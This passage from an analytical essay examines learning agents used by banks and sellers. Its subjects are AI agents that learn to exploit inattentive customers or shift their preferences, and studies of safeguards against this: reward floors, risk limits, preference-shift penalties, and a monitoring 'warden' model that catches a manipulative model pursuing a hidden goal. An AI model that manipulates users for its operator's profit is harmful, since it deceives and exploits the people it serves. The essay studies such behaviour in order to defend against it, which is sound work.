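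"Three times as likely" could mean 3% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 20%, and those would call for very different responses. The question also combined AI with all other digital tools, so a badly designed login page would count. Some people reported losing money, but a customer who gives up halfway through a payment is harmed because the tool doesn't work for her. An agent that influences her very effectively for the seller's benefit causes a different harm, and a system could reduce the first while increasing the second. The association's members run or supply many of these tools, which gives them a reason to play down failures, while firms that sell improvements or legal advice benefit when the failures look serious.

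Banks have also warned about other companies' agents. In September 2026 a group that included NatWest, Bank of America, ING and Capital One published a report on AI agents that shop for people. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* quotes the report's finding that "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests." The banks worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, type a customer's card details into a website, or steer her towards a payment method with weaker protection. They proposed that agents identify themselves in transactions and that companies explain more about how agents decide.

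These are sensible concerns, and banks know a lot about payment fraud. But banks also earn money from cards and could lose their direct contact with customers if an agent from OpenAI or Google chose how to pay. Their warning about payment methods with weaker protection is therefore also a warning about competitors. Their proposals for openness would be more convincing if they applied them equally to the systems that choose offers in their own apps.

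Regulated firms have the same interest in the dispute over general-purpose chatbots. Most of those that answered Mills's questions on competition complained that AI companies could influence financial decisions without following the same rules. The rules do differ, but a bank would benefit if regulators restricted the chatbots to close that gap, whether or not customers benefited.

### Why there are so few documented cases

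The record contains a faulty savings algorithm, a robo-adviser with a built-in conflict of interest, misleading advertisements and many warnings, but no clear public case of a bank's agent that learned by itself to exploit customers. Such agents may be rare, or the cases may be hard to detect.

The evidence that these agents are rare is strongest for those that act on accounts. In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were still preparing trials with retail customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected to let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting future plans.

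Legal 500 notes that the survey's detailed results come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector, so 2% is about two firms. Firms were also willing to use agents to communicate with customers. An agent that picks the wording of a loan offer has little autonomy in the survey's sense, because the customer makes the decision, but the wording is enough to change how many people borrow.

Rarity is a weaker explanation for the older kind of agent. Sellers have used bandits and similar methods for years, and the credit card letters and insurance renewals show that financial firms had a motive to profit from inattention long before they had language models. At least one of these firms has probably given a learning system a reward that favoured offers that profit from inattention, although this is an inference from motive and opportunity.

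A case might never become public. A customer has to realise that something went wrong before she can complain, and most of the people the e-book chatbot tried to persuade noticed no bias. If she does complain about a loan, she will probably describe the interest or the late fees, because she can't know that another customer saw a different offer.

To show that a company misled people, an enforcement authority must prove what those people saw and why it was misleading. It rarely needs to find out whether a person or an algorithm chose the words, and most companies settle before a court examines the question. A case that began with a learning agent could therefore be recorded as ordinary misleading advertising.

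The lack of public cases is some evidence against exploitation by hundreds of agents, but it can't rule out dozens. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each real case had a 5% chance of becoming public in a form that identified the agent's learning as the cause. The chance that none of 20 cases had become public would then be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For 100 cases it would be less than 1%. If each case had only a 1% chance of becoming public in this form, however, the chance that none of 100 cases had done so would be about 37%.

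The FCA plans to extend its major incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. This should reveal agents that send money to the wrong account or give customers false information. It is less likely to reveal an agent that exploits people, because the bank has to recognise a failure before reporting it. An agent that sells expensive loans to the customers least able to refuse them will raise the bank's sales, and managers may see nothing to report until those customers stop repaying.

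## Protections that have been tested and what they cost

Researchers have designed several ways to restrain a learning agent before it does damage. The oldest protect the firm that runs the agent, and they protect customers only if someone includes customer welfare in the calculation.

### A floor under the firm's reward

A new agent tends to make its worst choices early, while it is still exploring. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe a bandit that can never fall far behind the policy the firm already uses. Let $r_{a_i}$ be the expected reward of the offer that the agent makes at visit $i$, and $r_{b_i}$ the expected reward of the offer that the old policy would have made. At every visit $t$, the agent has to satisfy

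$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{a_i} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the old policy's earnings that the firm is prepared to lose.

The agent keeps a range of plausible values for how an offer's features affect the reward. It finds the offer that would do best under the most favourable of these values, then checks whether the constraint would still hold under the least favourable ones. If so, it makes the offer. Otherwise, it follows the old policy. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the old policy earns the same amount at every visit, and a new offer might earn nothing. The agent must then follow the old policy for nine visits before it can try the new offer once. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, it must follow the old policy for 99 visits.

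Kazerouni and colleagues prove that this caution reduces the firm's total reward by only a fixed amount, however long the agent runs, because the agent has to use the old policy only a limited number of times. The reduction is larger when $\alpha$ is small. Their simulation had 100 offers, and the old policy always chose the tenth best. An ordinary bandit often broke the constraint in its first 1,000 rounds, while the conservative one never did. The simulated rewards followed the linear form the algorithm assumes, so the test confirms the proof but doesn't show how well the method would work with real customers.

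In the two-offer example, the constraint protects only the customers who have less to lose. The old policy shows the savings account, A, to everyone and earns £2 per customer. An agent that learns to show the credit card, B, to inattentive customers earns £2.60, so it satisfies the constraint at any value of $\alpha$. The constraint limits only how often the agent shows B to attentive customers, on whom B earns the bank just £1. Attentive customers are £6 worse off with B than with A, while inattentive customers are £40 worse off.

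A bank could put customer welfare into the formula instead of income, but the formula adds up welfare across all customers. With 1,000 customers, A produces £10,000 of welfare, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would let the agent give up £1,000 of it, enough to show B to 25 inattentive customers.

### A limit on the worst outcomes

An average can hide a few very bad outcomes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents a general method that minimises one quantity while limiting the conditional value-at-risk of another, which is its average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The second quantity could be customers' losses, but in the paper's advertising test both were measured in clicks.

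The test used a simulator trained on records from the website of a very large company. An agent chose among four classes of advertisement for each user over 15 steps and received a reward of 1 for every click, with later clicks counting slightly less. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 clicks in the worst cases. The researchers tested the limit with two learning methods.

| Agent | Average clicks per user | Worst-case clicks, as reported |
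|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.396 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient with the limit | 0.287 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic | 0.581 | 0 |
| Actor-critic with the limit | 0.253 | 0.137 |

The limit reduced average clicks by 28% with one method and 56% with the other, which is a high price.

The worst-case figures can't describe the worst 5% of users, although the paper's definition implies that they do. Even a click at the last step counts for more than 0.7. If any of the worst 5% had clicked, more than 95% of users must have clicked, and the overall average would be about 0.7 or higher. The figures fit an average over the lowest 95% of users. On that reading, the unrestricted actor-critic agent got all its clicks from 5% of users, about 12 from each, while the restricted agent got about 2.5 clicks from each of its top users and a few from the others.

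On either reading, the worst case is a user who rarely clicks on advertisements. That is bad for the firm, but a user who ignores every advertisement may be doing fine.

The method would be more useful to customers if it limited their losses. With a perfect customer model, the average customer in the two-offer example still gains £2, so a rule that the average customer must not lose money would permit the bank's policy. The worst-off 5% all lose £30, so a limit on their average loss would prohibit it. But such a limit depends on estimates about relatively few people, and a bank has the least data on the rarest kinds of harm.

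### Penalising changes in what people want

Neither limit addresses an agent that changes what its customers want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict such changes before a firm deploys an agent, and to train the agent to avoid them.

The firm first trains a neural network on old records of what people saw and chose. The network estimates a person's preferences at the next step, and an assumed formula converts those preferences into the probability of each choice. The firm adjusts the network so that these predictions better match people's actual choices. It can then simulate a policy that nobody has used by predicting a person's preferences, drawing a choice, adding it to her history and repeating these steps.

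The agent's training objective has three parts:

$$V(\text{current}) + \nu_1 V(\text{original}) + \nu_2 V(\text{random}) .$$

Here $V$ is the expected value of the items that the person picks, judged by one set of preferences. The first term uses her preferences at the time, the second uses her original preferences, and the third uses the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. An agent that changes people until they like what it shows them scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

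Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They designed these users so that an agent could gain by moving them towards certain preferences. The table gives the total value of what the users picked.

| Agent | By current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
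| Long-run with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run agent produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would originally have seen no value in. The penalty fixed this but reduced the long-run agent's engagement by 30%. The paper calls the reduction slight, and engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted agent. A firm already earning money from a long-run agent would probably not consider a 30% drop slight.

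Those results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers evaluated the agents with the trained network instead, the penalised agent still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the network overestimated the unpenalised agent's score. Measured by users' original preferences, the estimate was 1.28 and the true score was −0.08. The network is therefore more reliable for comparing two agents than for judging whether either is acceptable.

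### Whose preferences serve as the reference point

The penalty depends on what the agent's influence is compared with. Comparing it with a person's original preferences penalizes any change in them, even when she has simply learned something, and Carroll and colleagues call this a "very crude" proposal. They also use random recommendations, to approximate how her preferences would change without a recommender. Ideally they would use the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all the available content, but no such person exists to provide the data.

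A bank can harm customers even when it chooses offers at random. In the three-visit example, each showing of B has a 0.3 probability of making an attentive customer permanently inattentive. If the bank picks A or B at random, the probability that she has become inattentive before her third visit is $1 - 0.85^2$, or about 28%. If the bank deliberately shows B first and then A if she is still attentive, the probability is 30%, so the harmful strategy looks almost normal when compared with random offers.

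The bank could instead use "always show A" as the reference, which would expose the strategy immediately. But somebody then has to choose A as the proper standard, and that choice largely determines the result. A customer who learned from the bank that a pension fund suits her would also count as changed.

Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. They suggest investigating the policies it flags. This is better than treating a flag as proof of harm, because an investigator can ask why customers changed and whether they are glad they did.

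### Removing the motive to change the customer

A path-specific objective stops the agent from gaining by influencing a customer's preferences, though it doesn't penalise the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues cite 2022 work by Farquhar and others among proposals to keep recommenders from reasoning about how to manipulate people. In the causal diagram of user tampering, one route from an offer to a later reward passes through the customer's preferences. The designer calculates the reward as if this route didn't exist. The calculation uses the preferences the customer would have had after some reference offer, whatever the agent actually shows her.

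In the three-visit example, an ordinary long-run agent expects £6.80 if it starts with B and £6 if it always shows A. With A as the reference offer, the customer in the calculation stays attentive, so starting with B is worth $1 + 2 + 2 = £5$. The agent therefore always shows A, and the bank gives up £0.80 per customer.

This removes the agent's incentive to influence the customer, but its choices can still influence her. If B earned £2.10 from an attentive customer instead of £1, the agent would show B at every visit for the immediate income, and she would still have a 0.3 probability of becoming inattentive each time. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on short-sighted agents. In their simulation, the short-sighted agent pushed users in the same direction as the long-run agent, but less strongly.

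A path-specific objective also doesn't protect a customer who is already inattentive, because an agent can exploit her without changing her. It requires a reference offer and a causal model of how people change, and such a model is much harder to get than a record of clicks. One advantage it has over a penalty based on original preferences is that it gives the agent no reason to change a customer or to keep her as she is. Under that penalty, an agent can gain by preventing her from learning anything.

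### Rules for several aims at once

Firms already run agents that have to respect several limits. Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues (2026), in *BanditLP*, describe one that chooses marketing e-mails at LinkedIn. For each user $u$ and campaign $i$, it estimates the revenue $\hat r_{u,i}$ and the probability $\hat c_{u,i}$ that the user will unsubscribe. It then chooses the probability $x_{u,i}$ of sending each e-mail so as to

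$$\text{maximise } \sum_{u,i} x_{u,i}\,\hat r_{u,i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u,i} x_{u,i}\,\hat c_{u,i} \le C_{\text{unsub}}, \qquad \sum_i x_{u,i} \le C_{\text{cap}} \text{ for every } u .$$

The first limit applies to total unsubscriptions, and the second to the number of e-mails each person gets. Another rule guarantees a minimum number of e-mails for both consumer and business products. The agent explores using Thompson sampling, as the tax-filing agents did.

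A seven-week randomised trial compared two systems that both had limits and differed only in whether they explored. The one that explored raised revenue by 3.1% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 6.0%) and lowered the unsubscription rate by 1.5% relative to the other. These differences measure the effect of exploration. Because both systems had limits, the trial doesn't show how much revenue the limits cost.

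The offline tests give a better idea of that cost. An agent without limits earned the most but kept breaking the limits that the others had to follow. A simpler agent that had to follow them still broke the overall limit because its model of the costs was too crude, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the agent's inability to represent complicated relationships. The same could happen with a limit on harm, which works only if the bank's estimates of harm are reasonably accurate.

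A firm can learn from unsubscriptions which e-mails annoy people, but someone who buys an unsuitable product may stay subscribed for years. *BCRLSP* (2022) combines reinforcement learning with constrained optimisation to allocate cash bonuses to an app's users, and the constraint is the firm's own budget. A bank could add a constraint on customer welfare to such a system, although it matters whether the constraint applies to all customers together or to each person.

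### The price of protecting customers in the two-offer example

Suppose the bank's optimiser has to keep the average customer's gain at £6 or more. With a perfect model, it would show B to half of the inattentive customers and A to everyone else, and the bank would earn £2.30 per customer. The choice of which half sees B would be arbitrary, so the bank would treat people in the same position very differently.

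A limit for each person avoids this. Suppose the bank may not show a customer an offer that leaves them worse off, on average, than no offer. A customer who is inattentive with probability $p$ gains $4 - 34p$ from B on average, so the rule bars B when $p$ is above about 0.12. The bank wants to show B only when $p$ is above 0.25, so the rule bars B in every case where the bank would want to show it.

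The bank could instead add customer welfare to the agent's reward with a weight $w$. If the agent knows that a customer is inattentive, B scores $5 - 30w$ and A scores $2 + 10w$, so B scores higher only when $w$ is below 0.075. A smaller weight is enough when the agent is less certain that the customer is inattentive.

| Rule, with a perfect customer model | Inattentive customers who see B | Bank earns per customer | Average customer gains |
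|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | £2.60 | £2 |
| Income at least 90% of what A alone earns | All | £2.60 | £2 |
| Average gain of at least £6 | Half | £2.30 | £6 |
| No offer with an expected loss for the customer | None | £2 | £10 |
| Weight above 0.075 on customer welfare | None | £2 | £10 |

Full protection costs the bank £0.60 per customer and gives customers £8 more on average, so customers gain about £13 for each pound the bank gives up. The weight of 0.075 describes the same trade-off, since the bank earns only 7.5p for each pound an inattentive customer loses. With the signal that is right 80% of the time, protection costs the bank £0.32.

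Both full protections also remove the incentive for user tampering, because the bank has no reason to make a customer inattentive if it can't then profit by showing her B. In the three-visit example, a weight of 0.027 is enough to stop the agent from starting with B. The low costs depend on the invented figures, in which the customer loses much more from B than the bank gains. When a product moves money from the customer to the bank with little waste, saving the customer a pound costs the bank about a pound.

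### A second model that watches the conversation

All these protections need the firm's cooperation, but a customer could use an outside check without it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second language model, called a warden, that reads a user's conversation with the first as it happens. When the warden detects manipulation, it privately warns the user and gives advice. It can't block or change what the first model writes, and it doesn't see that model's private reasoning.

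The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned a warden to half of the conditions. Each person made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. The fund adviser, for example, tried to sell a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

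People made the choice that the manipulative AI steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so 65.4% overstates the AI's influence, but the comparison between the groups is sound. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment decision, 39 for file access, 38 for the board strategy and 19 for hiring. The reduction for hiring could have been due to chance.

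The warden also warned users about honest assistants. With a warden, people followed a helpful AI to the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest adviser's focus on the best average return as manipulation, and encouraged users' existing worries about the worst case. Some of the other refusals were harmless, since users who denied the coding assistant access to a whole folder usually offered to send it the files it needed.

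A warden's benefit therefore depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 9 in every 100 honest ones. If all these decisions matter equally, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. A bank's customer may be better off turning it on only for a loan or an investment than leaving it on for everything.

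Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with language models playing the users, in 14 scenarios that included voting and selling a charity a subscription it didn't need. The warden reduced the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also reduced the honest AI's by 14.8 percentage points. At those rates, about two in five conversations would have to be manipulative before the warden prevented more manipulative successes than honest ones.

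Even a weak warden greatly reduced manipulation. Manipulation succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% when it was as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging for customers, who may have only a free model to use against the bank's. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked nearly as well as a warden, though several wardens did better. No single simulated user predicted people's decisions well, so the human results deserve more weight.

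The researchers also told the manipulative AI some users' personality scores and level of financial knowledge, and found no significant benefit. The estimated effects ranged from a fall of 19 points in one task to a rise of 20 in another, so the study was too small to settle whether personal data helps the AI manipulate people.

A warden that monitors only the conversation can miss harm done through the choice of which product to show. In the two-offer example, the bank could describe the credit card fairly and still harm the customer by showing her that product. To detect this, the warden would need data showing that other customers are offered a savings account. The warden also processes everything the customer tells the bank, so she has to trust whoever runs it. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest using models that run on the user's own device.

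### Letting customers see and correct the model

A bank could show customers what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. The Augsburg design already allowed such corrections. A modern version might show a customer that the bank has inferred she is interested in risky shares because she looked one up last week, and let her delete the inference.

This protects people whom the model describes wrongly much more than those it describes correctly. For example, the signal that is right 80% of the time flags 16 inattentive and 16 attentive customers out of every 100, and the bank shows B to all 32. If all 16 attentive customers notice the mistake and correct it, each gains £6, and the bank's income rises from £2.32 to £2.48 per customer because the corrections improve its model. The 16 inattentive customers still see B, and they are probably the least likely to check their records.

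An inattentive customer would gain £40 by telling the bank that she is attentive, if the bank believed her. But the bank has little reason to believe her, and it could learn something from her making the change. Deleting a label may not help either, because in the tests on simulated users, a language model learned to target them by their favourite colour when that was the only clue.

Customers would have more control if they could restrict what the bank does with the model, for example by refusing all offers of credit. A customer can make that decision once, when she isn't short of money, without having to understand how the bank reached its conclusions. None of the experiments with sales agents described earlier gave people either option. A useful trial would compare what customers later paid in fees and interest, since many people may like having settings but never change them.

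### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty requires an adviser to put the customer's interests ahead of its own, not just to avoid harming the customer. Suppose the bank has a third offer, C, which earns it £3 and gives any customer £6. The rule against expected losses permits C, so the bank would show it to everyone. A loyal adviser would have to recommend A, which gives the customer £10. The bank would earn £1 less per customer than from C, and each customer would gain £4 more.

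A duty of loyalty only helps if it is built into the agent's reward. Telling an agent to be loyal is unreliable. When Wu and colleagues told language models to act only in the customer's interest, two of the models became more likely to recommend the expensive sponsored flight. The robo-adviser that Alsabah and colleagues modelled is loyal in a stronger sense, because its reward is the investor's benefit minus the cost of her time.

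The law already imposes such duties on some financial advisers. As in the Schwab case, an authority can usually enforce them only after it finds the conflict of interest, and by then clients may have lost money. A commission hidden in a reward function is also harder to find than one in a price list.

A strict duty may also lead firms to stop giving advice. A bank could call its assistant an information service, or offer advice only to customers who can afford it. Those who lost access would have to choose alone or ask a general-purpose chatbot not covered by that duty. Loyalty also doesn't settle whether an adviser should follow a customer's stated wishes or try to change her mind, a question Fridgen and colleagues left open in 2000.

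### Measuring welfare and finding the vulnerable

An agent records a click within seconds, but a bank may need a year to find out whether a loan did harm. The bank also sees only part of the harm. In the two-offer example, it knows about the £5 it earns from an inattentive customer, but much of her £30 loss comes from other lenders charging her more for later loans.

Suppose the bank therefore records her loss as £5. With a weight of 0.075 on welfare, B scores about 4.6 and A 2.75, so the agent goes back to showing B. The rule against expected losses still works if the bank knows exactly who is inattentive, because even a recorded loss of £5 is a loss. But it can fail with a poorer signal. If the signal is right 70% of the time, a flagged customer has about a 37% chance of being inattentive. The bank would calculate that she gains £0.68 from B on average, when she really loses about £8.50,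 and it would show B to 38% of its customers.

A narrower measure, such as missed payments, is easier to record, but an agent may find an unhelpful way to improve it. It could send useful reminders, but it could also refuse credit to everyone with little credit history, including people whom a loan would help. Surveys can fill some of the gaps without covering everybody. A bank that interviewed a random sample of 400 customers who took the card could estimate the share who hadn't understood the late fee to within about five percentage points.

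More personalized protections require the bank to know more about each customer. To apply the rule that bars B above a probability of 0.12, the bank needs an estimate of how inattentive each customer is, the same information that makes exploiting her profitable. The bank would have to keep this estimate from the sales agent, as it would a list of vulnerable customers.

Sometimes the bank can avoid making the estimate. In the example, the probability of inattention across all customers is 0.2, which is above 0.12, so the rule would bar B for everyone without modelling any individual customer. A cap on late fees would also remove the bank's reason to show B if it kept the bank's income from B at or below £2 for every customer. Insurers can likewise follow the British ban on price walking without finding out which customers never switch. Such general rules disadvantage people who would have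 used the product well. Nobody in the example prefers B to A, but in a real market some careful borrowers would lose a low introductory rate that other people's late fees had been paying for.
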